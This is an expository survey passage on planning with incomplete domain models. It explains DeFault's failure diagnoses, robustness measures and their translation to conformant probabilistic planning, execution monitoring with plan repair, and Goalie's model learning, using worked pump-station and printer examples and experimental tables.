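*Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains* (Weber, 2012) lists four ways an agent can handle gaps in its model: ignore them, plan around them, ask an expert, or learn by trial and error. FINDRISKS helps with planning around them, but another program must first supply several finished plans to compare. DeFault, a planner presented in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011), instead accounts for the gaps while it searches for a plan.

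In their notation, each action has known preconditions and effects, and also possible ones that may or may not be real. A completion is a full model made by deciding whether each possible entry is real (Weber and Bryce call it an interpretation). A model with *k* possible entries has 2ᵏ completions.

*Planning in Incomplete Domains* (Robertson, 2012) gives the example of a printer module that might jam when it takes an A4 sheet. The maker's specifications are incomplete, so the modeller lists the jam as a possible effect. Either every A4 sheet jams the module or none does, so the jam is not random, but the planner doesn't know which case holds.

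Robertson shows that Weber and Bryce's notation can express the same knowledge as Garland and Lesh's declarations. An unmentioned precondition might exist in Garland and Lesh's framework but does not exist in Weber and Bryce's, so Garland and Lesh list the impossible entries and Weber and Bryce list the possible ones. Listing possible entries takes less space when few are possible, and listing impossible ones takes less when most are possible.

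This difference matters when the modeller forgets a precondition. If nobody thinks of the valve, FINDRISKS still records an open precondition for start-pump, but the warning doesn't identify the missing fact and applies to every other action without a declaration. DeFault has no listed precondition to check, so it finds no way for [start-pump] to fail. If the modeller lists valve-open as a possible precondition, the model has two completions. The plan [start-pump] fails in one of them, and [open-valve, start-pump] works in both.

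### Three actions and 32 models

DeFault accepts a plan if it works under the most favourable reading of the model, in which possible preconditions and delete effects are ignored and possible add effects occur. If no plan reaches the goal in this most permissive completion, none will in any other. A pessimistic reading would guarantee that accepted plans succeed, but it would reject too many. In Robertson's printer example, it would probably leave no plan, even though the module may never jam.

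Weber and Bryce illustrate the cost of optimism with four facts, *p*, *q*, *r* and *g*. At the start *p* and *q* are true, and the goal is {*g*}. There are three actions:

| Action | Requires | May require | Adds | May add | Deletes | May delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *p*, *q* | *r* | – | *r* | – | *p* |
| *b* | *p* | – | *r* | – | *p* | *q* |
| *c* | *r* | *q* | *g* | – | – | – |

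Under the favourable reading, the plan [*a*, *b*, *c*] passes through the states {*p*, *q*}, {*p*, *q*, *r*}, {*q*, *r*} and {*q*, *r*, *g*}. The last state contains the goal, so the plan counts as valid.

The table has five uncertain entries and therefore 2⁵ = 32 completions. Write pre(*a*, *r*) for "*r* really is a precondition of *a*", and similarly for add and delete effects. Under strict execution semantics, the plan can fail at each step:

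- At the first step, *r* is false, so *a* is inapplicable if pre(*a*, *r*) holds. This is the case in 16 completions.
- At the second step, *b* needs *p*, which is gone if del(*a*, *p*) holds. This ruins another 8 completions.
- At the third step, *c* fails if *b* has deleted *q* and *c* needs it, which requires both del(*b*, *q*) and pre(*c*, *q*). This accounts for another 2.

The plan therefore fails in 26 of the 32 completions, although it is valid by DeFault's definition. The remaining entry, add(*a*, *r*), makes no difference because *b* supplies *r* anyway.

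Under generous semantics, an inapplicable action changes nothing, and the same plan fails in only 10 completions. For example, if pre(*a*, *r*) holds, *a* does nothing, but *b* can still add *r* and *c* can usually reach the goal.

### Carrying explanations of failure forward

DeFault does not test the completions one at a time. It attaches to every fact and action a logical formula, written d(·), that describes the completions in which the fact is missing or the action fails. Initially true facts have the formula "never" and all others have "always". For the action at step *t*, the rule is

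d(*a*ₜ) = d(*a*ₜ₋₁) ∨ ⋁ d(*p*ₜ) ∨ ⋁ (d(*p*′ₜ) ∧ pre(*a*ₜ, *p*′))

where *p* ranges over the known preconditions and *p*′ over the possible ones. An action therefore fails if an earlier action has failed, if a known precondition is missing, or if a possible precondition is both real and missing. The term for earlier actions makes the semantics strict.

The formulas for facts change with the action's effects:

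| Effect of *a*ₜ on *p* | When *p* is missing afterwards |
|---|---|
| Known add | d(*p*ₜ) ∧ d(*a*ₜ) |
| Possible add | d(*p*ₜ) ∧ (d(*a*ₜ) ∨ ¬add(*a*ₜ, *p*)) |
| Known delete | always |
| Possible delete | d(*p*ₜ) ∨ del(*a*ₜ, *p*) |
| None | d(*p*ₜ) |

In the example, *r* is missing at the start, so the formula for *a* is pre(*a*, *r*). Afterwards *p* is missing if del(*a*, *p*) holds. Action *b* needs *p* and comes after *a*, so its formula is pre(*a*, *r*) ∨ del(*a*, *p*). After *b*, the fact *q* is missing if del(*b*, *q*) holds. That matters to *c* only if pre(*c*, *q*) holds as well, which gives the formula for the whole plan:

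d(π) = pre(*a*, *r*) ∨ del(*a*, *p*) ∨ (del(*b*, *q*) ∧ pre(*c*, *q*))

These are the same conditions as in the count of 26.

### Counting diagnoses instead of models

DeFault could compare plans by counting the completions that satisfy each formula. Exact counting is intractable in general. Binary decision diagrams, which store a logical formula as a graph, make the counting itself fast, but the graph can become exponentially large.

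Weber and Bryce therefore tried counting prime implicants, which they also call diagnoses. A diagnosis is a minimal set of conditions that together make the plan fail. The example has two diagnoses of size one, pre(*a*, *r*) and del(*a*, *p*), and one of size two, which combines del(*b*, *q*) with pre(*c*, *q*). A diagnosis of size one covers half of all completions and a diagnosis of size two covers a quarter, so small ones usually matter more. DeFault ranks plans with fewer diagnoses of size one higher, breaking ties by comparing those of size two, and so on. It can also reduce computation by ignoring diagnoses above a chosen size.

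Larger diagnoses identify failures that Garland and Lesh's critical risks do not cover. Robertson describes a subgoal that two actions establish, each of which could fail for a different reason. Because the subgoal has two sources, it is not vulnerable to any single gap, but two gaps together can defeat it. A diagnosis of size two records that combination.

DeFault's comparison can still favor the plan that fails in more completions. Suppose one plan has a single diagnosis of size one, so it fails in half of the completions. Another has no diagnosis of size one but three of size two that share no conditions, so it fails in 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%, of the completions. DeFault ranks the second plan higher.

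DeFault also treats minimizing failures as a secondary goal. It first prefers states that seem to need the fewest further actions, according to an estimate that ignores known delete effects. Failure formulas influence which actions go into this estimate and break ties between states. In informal trials, Weber and Bryce found that putting failures first greatly limited the size of problem the planner could handle. Because of this search order, DeFault may stop at a short plan when a longer one would work in more completions.

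### What the extra reasoning costs

Weber and Bryce tested DeFault on four domains. They added uncertain entries to the domains at random, up to 10,000 in one problem. In one domain, a treasure hunter crosses a grid where a troll under a bridge may take the treasure. In another, a printer's documentation does not fully specify which paper sizes each module accepts. Each planner had 20 minutes per problem.

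The baseline used Fast Forward's search estimate and ignored the uncertain entries. Three versions of DeFault counted diagnoses up to size one, two or three, and a fourth counted completions with decision diagrams. The last two columns show the number of problems on which each version's plan worked in more completions than the baseline's plan, and the number on which it worked in fewer.

| Planner | Problems solved | Better than baseline | Worse than baseline |
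|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,751 | – | – |
| Diagnoses up to size 1 | 1,075 | 629 | 155 |
| Diagnoses up to size 2 | 1,081 | 619 | 161 |
| Diagnoses up to size 3 | 1,056 | 594 | 161 |
| Counting completions | 1,005 | 512 | 123 |

When the two planners' plans differed in quality, the version of DeFault that used only single diagnoses produced the better plan about four times out of five. But it solved only 61% as many problems as the baseline. The quality comparison must leave out the problems that only the baseline solved, since there were at least 676 of these and the baseline's plan was rated better just 155 times. The improvement therefore applies to the problems that DeFault solved, and the table doesn't show how large it was. The loss of coverage varied by domain. In a domain that models chemical reactions in cells, the single-diagnosis version solved 175 problems and the baseline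 509, while in a bartering domain they solved 394 and 465.

Exact counting had no clear advantage. The single-diagnosis version found a better plan than the decision-diagram version 208 times and a worse one 189 times, and it solved more problems. More detailed diagnoses did not help with the least complete models, either. In the bartering domain, the versions with limits of one, two and three solved 106, 128 and 129 problems when each uncertain entry was added with probability 0.25, and 140, 138 and 137 when the probability was 0.75. Weber and Bryce suggest that detailed reasoning takes too much computation as uncertainty grows.

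Weber and Bryce also translated the problems for POND, an existing planner that looks for a fixed sequence of actions with a high enough probability of reaching the goal. POND solved only 232 of them. They concluded that existing planners of this kind were not directly suited to incomplete models. They also used DeFault's plans in an agent called Goalie, which learns about uncertain entries as it acts.

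The quality measure in these experiments covers only entries that the modeller has listed as uncertain, so it leaves out preconditions that nobody thought of. It also treats every completion as equally likely, whereas an engineer may be nearly sure that a pump needs an open valve and doubt that it needs a closed guard. Kambhampati notes that such a measure is easy to extend to completions that differ in likelihood.

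## Measuring and raising a plan's chance of success

If the modeller gives each possible precondition and effect its own probability, a planner no longer has to treat all completions as equally likely. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2013) uses such probabilities to define a plan's robustness as the total probability of the completions in which the plan reaches its goal.

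### Weights and completions

Their example is a robot that carries balls from one room to another. The modeller suspects that the gripper has a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls, so they list "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of the pick-up action. The gripper may also need cleaning, so the modeller lists "the ball is dirty" as a possible add effect. These two entries give four completions.

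Each possible entry has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which is the modeller's estimate of the probability that the entry is real. The default is ½. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the entries are independent, so the probability of a completion Mᵢ is a product with one factor per entry: *w* if the entry is real in Mᵢ, and 1 − *w* if it is not. The robustness of a plan π is then

*R*(π) = Σ Pr(Mᵢ), summed over the completions Mᵢ in which π reaches the goal

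Suppose an engineer gives valve-open a weight of 0.95 as a precondition of start-pump. The plan [start-pump] then has a robustness of 0.05, and [open-valve, start-pump] has 1. Garland and Lesh's risk count ranked these plans in the opposite order. Nguyen and colleagues criticise that measure as only loosely connected to the likelihood that a plan will succeed.

A robustness of 0.8 means the modeller is 80% confident that the plan will work, not that four runs out of five will succeed. The real model is fixed, so under the assumptions of classical planning, the same plan from the same starting state either always works or always fails. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in an earlier paper with the same title, make this point about the gripper. If the fault is real, every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails, so retrying is useless. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success,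 at least one of three attempts would succeed with a probability of 87.5%.

Other research deals with variation between runs. Fox, Howey and Long's *Exploration of the Robustness of Plans* (2006) examines what happens to plans with timed actions when the timing in execution differs from the schedule. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish this from their own problem, in which the action descriptions are incomplete. For example, a plan might tolerate a valve that opens ten seconds late and still fail because the model omits the valve.

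### Two actions and eight completions

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three facts and two actions. Only *p*₂ is true at the start, and the goal is {*p*₃}.

| Action | Requires | May require | Adds | May add | May delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | – | *p*₁ | *p*₂, *p*₃ | – | – |
| *a*₂ | *p*₂ | – | – | *p*₃ | *p*₁ |

The three uncertain entries give eight completions. Whether *a*₂ deletes *p*₁ makes no difference to the plan [*a*₁, *a*₂], because nothing needs *p*₁ afterwards, so the completions fall into four pairs. The last column gives each pair's probability when the modeller thinks it very likely that *a*₁ requires *p*₁ and sets that weight to 0.9.

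| *a*₁ requires *p*₁ | *a*₂ adds *p*₃ | Outcome | Equal weights | Weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | *a*₁ supplies *p*₃ | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | both actions supply *p*₃ | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| yes | yes | *a*₁ does nothing, *a*₂ supplies *p*₃ | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| yes | no | failure | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Adding up the successful rows gives a robustness of ¾ with equal weights and 0.55 with the higher weight.

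### What happens after an action fails

If *a*₁ does nothing and *a*₂ reaches the goal, the plan succeeds only under generous execution semantics. Under strict semantics, the plan would fail at *a*₁ in that case, and its robustness would be 0.5 with equal weights and 0.1 with the higher weight.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer the generous semantics because anyone who plans with an incomplete model should expect some actions to fail, and a planner should be able to insert backups. Under strict semantics, one failed action makes the whole plan fail, so a backup for that action can never help. The choice of semantics can change which plan is most robust. The single-step plan [*a*₂] has a robustness of 0.5 under either semantics. With the weight of 0.9, [*a*₁, *a*₂] is better under generous semantics, with a robustness of 0.55, but [*a*₂] alone is better under strict semantics because trying *a*₁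 first would lower the robustness to 0.1.

The effect is larger in the three-action example that Weber and Bryce use for DeFault, where the plan [*a*, *b*, *c*] fails in 26 of 32 completions under strict semantics and in 10 under generous semantics. The 10 failures arise as follows:

- In 16 completions *a* really requires *r*, which is false, so *a* does nothing. Action *b* then supplies *r*, and *c* fails only if *b* deletes *q* and *c* needs it. That happens in 4 of the 16.
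- In 8 completions *a* runs and leaves *p* in place. Again *b* supplies *r*, and *c* fails for the same reason in 2 of the 8.
- In the remaining 8, *a* runs and deletes *p*, so *b* does nothing. The plan can still succeed if *a* has added *r*, but in 4 of the 8 it has not.

The robustness therefore rises from 6/32 to 22/32. The plan is more likely to succeed when *a* fails (12 of 16 completions) than when it runs (10 of 16), because *a* contributes little and may destroy *p*, which *b* needs. Leaving *a* out is even better, since [*b*, *c*] succeeds in 24 of 32 completions under either semantics.

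Generous semantics assumes that a failed attempt is harmless, which is false for many machines. If the pump needs an open valve, the model predicts that in the plan [start-pump, open-valve, start-pump] the first attempt to start the pump changes nothing and the second succeeds, so the plan has a robustness of 1. But a real motor may burn out when it strains against a shut valve, and then the second attempt fails too. With the engineer's weight, strict semantics would give this plan a robustness of 0.05, while [open-valve, start-pump] scores 1 under both semantics. A modeller who knows what a failed attempt does could describe the damage as an effect, but that again requires knowing about the missing condition.

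### Why robustness is hard to compute

Checking a plan against one completion is easy, but totaling the results over all completions is hard. Nguyen and colleagues state that computing robustness is #P-complete when all completions have equal weight. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions when each proposed solution is easy to check, and its complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

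Their proof starts from a known counting problem about formulas such as (*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*), in which every clause joins two variables without negation. The problem is to count the true-or-false settings of the variables that satisfy every clause. The proof translates each formula into a model and a plan. For each variable, the model has an action that may add a fact of the same name. For each clause, it has two actions, one per variable, which require that variable's fact and add a goal fact for the clause. The plan lists all the variable actions, then all the clause actions. Under generous semantics, it reaches the goal in exactly those completions that correspond to settings satisfying the formula.

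Five of the eight possible settings of the three variables in the formula above satisfy it, so the corresponding plan has a robustness of 5/8. A fast, exact method for computing robustness could also be used to count the solutions of any such formula, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

### Turning an unknown model into an unknown starting state

Nguyen and colleagues did not write a new planner in 2013. They translated the search for a robust plan into conformant probabilistic planning, which looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability, without observing anything along the way. The translation moves all the uncertainty from the actions to the starting state:

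1. For each possible entry, add a hidden fact that is true if the entry is real. No action ever changes it.
2. Replace each action with a version that has no preconditions but has conditional effects, which occur only if certain facts hold. There is one conditional effect for every combination of that action's possible entries.
3. Make the starting state uncertain. The ordinary facts are as before, and the hidden facts are true with the probabilities given by the weights, so each possible starting state corresponds to one completion.
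4. Keep the goal, and ask for a plan that reaches it with a probability of at least ρ, the required robustness.

The pick-up action has two possible entries, so it has four conditional effects. Its known preconditions are that the ball and the robot are in the same room and that the gripper is free.

| Really needs a light ball | Really makes the ball dirty | The robot gets the ball if | Ball dirty afterwards |
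|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the known preconditions hold and the ball is light | yes |
| yes | no | the known preconditions hold and the ball is light | unchanged |
| no | yes | the known preconditions hold | yes |
| no | no | the known preconditions hold | unchanged |

If none of the four conditions holds, nothing happens, which is how the translation reproduces generous semantics.

A plan has a robustness of at least ρ exactly when its translated version reaches the goal with a probability of at least ρ. Nguyen and colleagues sketch the proof of this theorem in the 2011 paper. Each completion has one matching starting state with the same probability. By induction, executing the original plan in that completion and the translated plan from that state gives the same ordinary facts after every step. The original plan therefore succeeds in a completion exactly when the translated plan succeeds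 from the matching state, so the two plans have the same total probability of success. A program can look for the most robust plan by repeating the search with increasing values of ρ.

The translation's drawback is its size. An action with *k* possible entries acquires 2ᵏ conditional effects, so ten possible entries on one action produce 1,024 effects.

### Robots and satellites

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by giving translated problems to an existing planner, Probabilistic-FF, with a limit of 15 minutes each. In the Logistics domain, three heavy containers in each of two cities must go to the other city. Robots from *m* manufacturers are available in both cities to load the trucks. For each manufacturer, there is a 0.7 probability that none of its robots can load heavy containers; otherwise, they can load all six. A plan that uses robots from *k* manufacturers as backups for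 each other has a robustness of 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.83 for one to five manufacturers.

Each cell gives the number of actions in the plan and the planning time in seconds. "None" means that no plan meets the threshold.

| Threshold ρ | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 4 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 32 / 11 | 36 / 26 | 40 / 58 | 44 / 122 | 48 / 246 |
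| 0.4 and 0.5 | none | 42 / 42 | 50 / 108 | 58 / 253 | 66 / 551 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 50 / 108 | 58 / 253 | 66 / 551 |
| 0.7 | none | none | none | 58 / 253 | 66 / 552 |
| 0.8 | none | none | none | none | 66 / 551 |
| 0.9 | none | none | none | none | none |

With five manufacturers, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthens the plan from 48 actions to 66. Most of that increase is unnecessary, because the planner uses robots from all five manufacturers at 0.4, although two are enough by the formula, or three according to Nguyen and colleagues. The plan stays at 66 actions up to a threshold of 0.8, where all five are needed. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the unnecessary actions to the planner's search estimate, which ignores all but one condition of each conditional effect, and the 2011 paper adds that the translation ignores action costs.

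Even so, the backups help. In their reply to reviewers, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published, Nguyen and colleagues compare these plans with those of the classical planner FF. FF ignores the annotations, so it doesn't add a second manufacturer as a backup, and all of its Logistics plans have a robustness of 0.3.

In the Satellite domain, two satellites carry instruments whose lenses are made from *m* materials, and a faulty material spoils every image taken through it. The paper describes the probabilities, which range from 0.25 for the first material to 0.45 for the fifth, as chances of a fault, but the results fit only if they are chances of a good image. With two materials, the chance of at least one good image is then at most 1 − 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.475, which matches the highest threshold met.

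| Threshold ρ | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 4 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 10 / under 1 | 10 / under 1 | 10 / under 1 | 10 / under 1 | 10 / under 1 |
| 0.3 | none | 10 / under 1 | 10 / under 1 | 10 / under 1 | 10 / under 1 |
| 0.4 | none | 37 / 18 | 37 / 25 | 10 / under 1 | 10 / under 1 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 37 / 26 | 37 / 79 | 37 / 199 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 53 / 217 | 37 / 94 | 37 / 217 |
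| 0.7 | none | none | none | 53 / 462 | time out |
| 0.8 | none | none | none | none | time out |
| 0.9 | none | none | none | none | none |

More materials make higher robustness possible but slow the search. At a threshold of 0.7, the planner finds a 53-action plan with four materials. With five, it runs out of time, although a plan that meets the threshold exists.

Nguyen and colleagues built both domains with backups available. In the 2011 paper, they also added uncertain entries at random to four standard domains. The planner had few opportunities to improve a plan in those domains and struggled to reach the required robustness in time. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the method would work beyond "toy problems".

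### How far to trust the number

Another reviewer asked where the weights come from. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the modeller must supply them or a program must learn them, and left the question for later research. Small errors in the weights matter because they can add up across a plan. In Logistics, the five-manufacturer plan has a robustness of 0.83 if each make has a 0.7 chance of being faulty, but only 0.41 if the true chance is 0.9. The real model doesn't change between runs, so a modeller can't check a weight by running the same plan many times. The modeller would need many separate judgements to see whether about 70% of the entries with a weight of 0.7 turn out to be real.

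Independence is a strong assumption, especially for backups. If all five manufacturers buy their grippers from one supplier, their robots may all have the same fault, and the plan's robustness falls back to 0.3 however many manufacturers' robots it uses. The translation can in principle represent such dependencies, because Probabilistic-FF accepts a starting state in which the hidden facts depend on each other. Nguyen and colleagues chose not to ask for them because modellers would have to supply much more information.

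The definition also requires the real model to be one of the completions. If it isn't, even [start-pump] can have a robustness of 1. An engineer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model omits something relevant can conclude only that a plan with a robustness of 0.9 has at least a 72% chance of success, because nothing is known about how the plan does if something is missing.

### Bounds and past plans

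By 2017, Nguyen and his co-authors had concluded that the translation suited only small problems. *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014) introduced their alternative, a planner called PISA. PISA takes robustness into account during the search, but uses a lower and an upper bound instead of the exact value.

Bounds on robustness can avoid the counting. Suppose a plan fails if entries *x* and *y* are both real, or if *x* and *z* are both real, and each entry has a weight of ½. Each combination has a ¾ chance of not occurring. The plan must avoid both, so its robustness is at most ¾. Multiplying the two chances as if they were independent gives 9/16, which is a lower bound because the combinations share *x* and so tend to occur together. The exact robustness is 5/8. With dozens of overlapping combinations, the exact count may take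 too long, but the product is still easy to compute.

PISA uses a stochastic local search, which explores nearby alternatives partly at random, and uses its bounds to estimate how far a partial plan is from a robust solution. Nguyen and Kambhampati report that it produced better plans in less time than a state-of-the-art planner for incomplete models in most of the domains they tested. Nguyen's dissertation, *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models* (2014), identifies that planner as DeFault and compares how often each planner's plan was more robust and how long each took to reach the same robustness. The gain in speed was valuable because DeFault had solved far fewer problems than a planner that ignored the uncertain entries.

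*Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) extends PISA to CPISA, which uses records of past successful plans to make new plans more robust and to reduce the modelling work. Each success rules out every completion in which the plan would have failed. In the two-action example with the weight of 0.9, suppose [*a*₁, *a*₂] has reached the goal once. That excludes the case in which *a*₁ needs *p*₁ and *a*₂ does not add *p*₃, so the probability that *a*₂ adds *p*₃ rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The robustness of the short plan [*a*₂] rises to the same value. After this update, the two entries are no longer independent, even if the modeller's original estimates were.

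Zhuo, Nguyen and Kambhampati had already combined incomplete models with past plans in two 2013 papers. RIM, from *Refining Incomplete Planning Domain Models through Plan Traces*, uses traces of past plans to improve the model. ML-CBP, from *Model-Lite Case-Based Planning*, draws on a library of past plans, or cases, to build a new one.

### When the missing fact has no name

All these methods need a list of facts that an action might depend on. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020), in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, consider a robot that delivers objects from a 3D printer to a person. A freshly printed object is hot and needs coolant first, but the robot's model has no term for temperature, so nobody can list it as a possible precondition. The optimal plan under this model is [deliver], whether or not the object is hot.

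The robot also has traces from a human teacher who knows the real model and always chooses an optimal plan. When the teacher performs [apply-coolant, deliver], the first step is unnecessary under the robot's model. An optimal plan has no unnecessary steps, so the robot's model must be missing something that makes the coolant necessary.

The method of Sharma and colleagues then invents one or more new facts and tries adding them to the preconditions and effects of the known actions, and if necessary to the starting state. A candidate model must pass these tests:

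- The teacher's plan runs in the candidate and reaches the goal.
- Leaving out any one action makes the plan fail.
- The candidate allows no cheaper plan.

Among the models that pass, the method keeps those with the fewest new facts and the fewest changes. In the printer example, one candidate would have an unnamed fact that apply-coolant adds and deliver requires. The robot would not know that the fact concerns temperature, but it would apply the coolant before delivering. Usually several candidates remain, so Sharma and colleagues use a version of the translation into conformant probabilistic planning to find the plan most likely to succeed across them.

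Sharma and colleagues tested the method by deleting up to three kinds of fact from two planning domains, one about planetary rovers and one about gold mining. The fastest version succeeded in all 134 test cases, with plans that were on average at most 1.25 actions longer than the optimum. Plans from the unrepaired models failed in all 134. Because the researchers supplied enough traces in each domain for every test to succeed, the perfect score is less informative than the number of traces needed, which was between two and six. Search time grew quickly with the number of missing facts. With one missing, the fastest version took at most about three minutes, but with three missing from the rover domain, it took about seven hours and examined more than a million models.

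The choice of deleted facts also favoured the method. Each fact was an effect of one action and a precondition of another, and none was true at the start, so an optimal teacher had to take a visible extra step to achieve it. If the teacher only delivers objects that have already cooled, every trace is just [deliver]. These traces agree with the robot's model, so the method leaves it unchanged. A teacher who applies coolant out of habit causes the opposite error, in which the robot adds a requirement that doesn't exist.

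Sharma and colleagues also adopt generous semantics, which fits badly with another of their examples. In a simulated packing task, the robot's original model has no term for fragile items, so the robot drops one into a box and stacks another item on top. With the repaired model, it places the fragile item carefully over a sturdy one. But if a plan still drops the fragile item in a completion where dropping requires a sturdy one, under generous semantics the robot keeps holding it. A later step may then place it safely, so the plan can count as a success even though in a real warehouse the item would already be broken.

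## Detecting failure during execution and repairing the model

A planner can weigh the uncertain entries in a model, but it needs evidence from outside the model to find out which are correct. Running a plan supplies some of that evidence. In execution monitoring, a program compares the state the model predicts after each action with the state sensors report, and stops the plan when they differ.

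### Monitoring and replanning

A simple monitor repeats four steps:

1. It checks that the next action's listed preconditions hold in the observed state.
2. It works out which state the model predicts after the action.
3. It has the machine carry out the action and reads the sensors.
4. If the observed state differs from the prediction, it asks the planner for a new plan that starts from the observed state.

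At the pump station, the flawed model M predicts {pump-on, flow} after start-pump. With the valve shut, the sensors report neither fact, so the monitor stops the plan.

In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) call any difference between the observed and predicted states an anomaly, and call it a predicted failure if it also leaves a later step without a precondition. If closing the guard unexpectedly switches on a lamp, that is an anomaly, but start-pump can still go ahead. The paper compares three programs that repair hierarchical plans, which break large tasks into smaller ones. REWRITE plans again after every anomaly and was often the slowest. The other two, SHOPFIXER and IPYHOPPER, try to change as little of the plan as possible. The paper also cites 2006 experiments by Maria Fox and others, in which repairing the old plan after a disruption was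 faster and changed less than planning from scratch.

These methods suit disruptions from outside, such as somebody moving an object, because the model is still correct afterwards. They do not fix an omission from the model. After the failed start at the pump station, the observed state is still empty and M and the goal are unchanged, so a deterministic planner returns [start-pump] again, however often it fails. Forbidding the failed plan helps only a little. M accepts five two-step plans that produce flow (every pair that includes start-pump), and only [open-valve, start-pump] works. A planner that picks one of the five at random has a one-in-five chance of picking the plan that works, and it faces the same choice on the next problem because M still lacks the precondition.

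Monitoring is also limited to failures that sensors can detect. The robot that put down its key would notice the missing delete effect at once only if it could sense what its hand holds. A monitor finds no contradiction when the pump runs with the guard open. The system must also be able to recover from the failure. If the motor has burnt out against the shut valve, the monitor detects the problem, but no new plan can restore the flow.

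### Repairing the plan on a robot

LOGIV, the system in which Lu and colleagues run VAL before a robot moves, also monitors and repairs the plan during execution. It uses the validated plan to build a graph of which action supplies each condition that a later action needs. Before and after every action, the language model GPT-4o extracts facts from camera images, and LOGIV combines them with the robot's sensor data. It checks the action's preconditions and effects, and whether the results of earlier actions still hold. In a task where the robot builds a small bridge, LOGIV detects if a support is knocked out of place while the robot is grasping the beam, even if the grasp succeeds.

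It then tries to keep the unfinished actions and plan only what they are missing. To find that out, it works backwards from the goal through the actions it wants to keep. At each action *a*, it replaces the set of required facts *N* with

(*N* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

and gives up if *a* deletes something in *N*. Placing the beam requires the robot to hold it, for example, but the earlier grasping action supplies that fact and itself requires an empty gripper. The repair therefore has to leave the gripper empty and does not have to put the beam in it. VAL checks the repair together with the actions that follow it before the robot continues.

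Lu and colleagues tested LOGIV in simulation on 20 two-armed tasks with three control policies, which turn each planned action into movements. On the ten tasks from the RoboTwin V2 benchmark, they disturbed the scene once in each run. One of the policies succeeded in 32% of these runs without LOGIV and in 60% with it. Three other recovery methods reached 56% to 58%, so most of the gain came from having any recovery method. LOGIV's success fell to 48% without the check on earlier results, but only to 57% without VAL's check on the repaired plan, a small difference for 100 runs. On real robots, the control policy succeeded in 12 of 30 trials alone and in 17 with LOGIV.

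The PDDL model stayed fixed throughout these experiments. If it lacked a precondition, LOGIV could detect that an action's effects were missing, but its planner would search for a repair using the same faulty model. At the pump station, the published algorithm would propose start-pump again after each failure until it reached its execution limit.

### Looking for the cause

Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012), in *DISCOVERHISTORY*, criticise replanning methods for repairing a plan without identifying why it failed. They describe how NASA's Opportunity rover moved less than expected while crossing a Martian dune in May 2005. Its operators could not fully see the ground, but assumed the rover was stuck in loose soil and planned an escape on that basis.

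Their program looks for such explanations automatically. It takes the history of actions and observations and searches for the fewest changes that remove every contradiction. It may add an unobserved event, remove an event it had assumed, or change its assumption about a hidden fact in the starting state. If a rover tries to drive east and stays where it is, the program can remove the event "rover moves" and assume that a hidden pit kept the rover in place. In two modified competition domains, an agent with this ability reached its goals significantly more often than the same agent without it.

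The program treats the action descriptions as correct and looks for errors in the agent's beliefs about the situation. It therefore cannot explain the failed start by the shut valve if the model, like M, has no link between valve and pump. Default reasoning has the same limitation.

### What Goalie learns from each action

Weber and Bryce designed their agent Goalie to correct the action descriptions as it acts. As with their planner DeFault, the modeller supplies a list of possible preconditions and effects. Goalie keeps a logical formula φ that describes what it has learned about them. The formula also contains the proposition *fail*, which means that an earlier action in the current plan has failed. Weber and Bryce assume that Goalie observes the whole state and that a failed action leaves the state unchanged.

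If the state changes, the action must have succeeded, and Goalie draws these conclusions, which together form the condition *o*⁺:

- A possible precondition that was false beforehand is not real.
- A possible add effect is real if the fact has just appeared, and not real if the fact was absent both before and after.
- A possible delete effect is real if the fact has just disappeared, and not real if the fact was present both before and after.

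If the state stays the same, the action may have failed, or it may have succeeded without changing anything. Goalie then adds a weaker condition to φ:

(*fail* ∧ *o*⁻) ∨ *o*⁺

Here *o*⁻ means that at least one possible precondition that was false beforehand is real.

In Weber and Bryce's earlier three-action example, action *a* requires *p* and *q*, may require *r*, may add *r* and may delete *p*. Each of the three uncertain entries may be real or not, which gives eight combinations. Suppose Goalie runs *a* in the state {*p*, *q*}. If the new state is {*p*, *q*, *r*}, only one combination remains, in which *a* adds *r* but does not require *r* or delete *p*. If the state is still {*p*, *q*}, five combinations remain. In four of them, *a* requires *r* and has failed. In the fifth, none of the three uncertain entries is real.

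Later evidence can show which case it was. Suppose another action makes *r* true, Goalie runs *a* again, and this time *p* becomes false. Then *a* deletes *p*, so a successful first attempt would have deleted it too. The first attempt must have failed, which means *a* requires *r*. Once φ implies *fail*, Goalie makes a new plan, keeping what it has learned about the actions and resetting *fail*.

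Goalie also makes a new plan if the next action is certain to fail, but it tries actions that might fail because it has no other way to learn about them.

The pump station example shows a gap in these rules. Suppose the modeller lists valve-open as a possible precondition of start-pump, and the first attempt changes nothing. The rules as published use only uncertain entries, so they cannot rule out that start-pump succeeded without producing flow, even though M lists flow as a certain effect. Checking the certain effects as well would show at once that start-pump needs the valve open. If the modeller never listed valve-open, *o*⁻ has no possible preconditions to include and is false. The attempt then counts as a success, and Goalie learns nothing about the valve.

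### Is a careful plan worth the computation?

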